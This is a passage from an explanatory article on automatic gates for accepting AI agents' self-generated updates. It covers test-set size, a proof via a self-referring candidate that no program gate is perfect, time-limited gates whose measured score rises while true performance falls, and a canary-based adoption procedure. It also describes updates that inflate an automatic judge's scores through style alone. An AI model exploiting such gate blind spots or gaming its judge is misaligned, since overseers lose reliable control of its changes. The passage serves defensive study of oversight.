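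More test data helped more reliably than a stricter rule. Increasing the test set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the real gain on question sorting by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, but made no clear difference on school mathematics.

The models, tasks and test sets differ too much between these studies to say which result would hold for a given agent. The final score is also an incomplete measure for a deployed agent, because customers use every version, not only the last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, greedy acceptance ended only about one point lower on average, but during a typical run it lost up to 5 points that it had already gained. The shop can reasonably choose a strict gate to avoid such losses, even if the final score is no higher.

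### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

More test data cannot make a gate right about every possible update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that can run any program. In the simplest version, an agent's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The gate is a program that always finishes with a decision, and no such program can accept every update that raises the true score and reject all others.

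Suppose such a gate exists and the current agent scores 0. Someone can then write a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, ensures that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The candidate does the opposite of what the gate predicts:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
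- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

Either way the gate makes a mistake, so a perfect gate cannot exist. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean and extended the result to gates that only have to find one improvement among the proposals, and to gates that make random choices and err at most a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of this kind.

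A gate must reject bad updates and accept good ones. It can easily meet either demand alone by rejecting or accepting everything. Practical gates fall between these extremes. TRUST, for example, rejected at least roughly four in five real improvements.

A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, runs each for at most a million steps, and counts only what the candidate has output by then. The gate can then find an improvement whenever there is one among those candidates, as measured within the limit. The self-referring candidate scores 0 because it has to run the gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than a million steps.

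But the gate now measures only what happens within the limit, so the true score can fall while the measured score rises. In a ten-task version of an example by Moser and colleagues, the first agent solves every task correctly but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but wrong on another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The example involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate.

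The shop's gate would have the same blind spot if it scored claims before the finance reports arrived. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. For the shop, this would mean rescoring the current version after the reports arrive.

### Adding a canary after the test

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, combines several of these ideas in one procedure:

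1. The agent proposes a change and the system freezes it, so that nobody can adjust it to the test.
2. The gate compares it with existing versions on fresh tasks. On at least one main goal, the candidate must beat the current version by a useful amount. On each protected ability, it may fall only slightly below a fixed reference version.
3. The candidate must pass mandatory checks, for example on tool permissions, data access and spending limits. A high score cannot make up for a failure here.
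4. The change goes through a canary deployment before the system adopts it permanently.

Lonkar also tests the judge that scores the agent. An update can change an agent's style in a way that raises an automatic judge's scores without improving the work, so the procedure compares the judge with a more trusted evaluation, such as a panel of people, on a new sample for every candidate. This check would matter for the shop if a language model graded its agent's replies.

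The reference version will eventually need replacing, and each replacement can let some loss accumulate again. If the shop adopted a new reference every three months and allowed a 2-point loss each time, a protected ability could fall 8 points in a year. Lonkar therefore requires a direct comparison between the old and new references and keeps a running total of the permitted losses.

The canary is meant to reveal candidates that pass the tests but fail under real traffic or interact badly with a live payment system. It can't make up for a badly designed test. Lonkar has tested the statistical part only in a simulation, not with a real agent.

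An agent that wrote 50 rules a day would add 700 during the shop's two-week wait for the finance reports. The shop would have to test rules in the canary in large batches, and one harmful rule in a batch could make it reject hundreds of useful ones.
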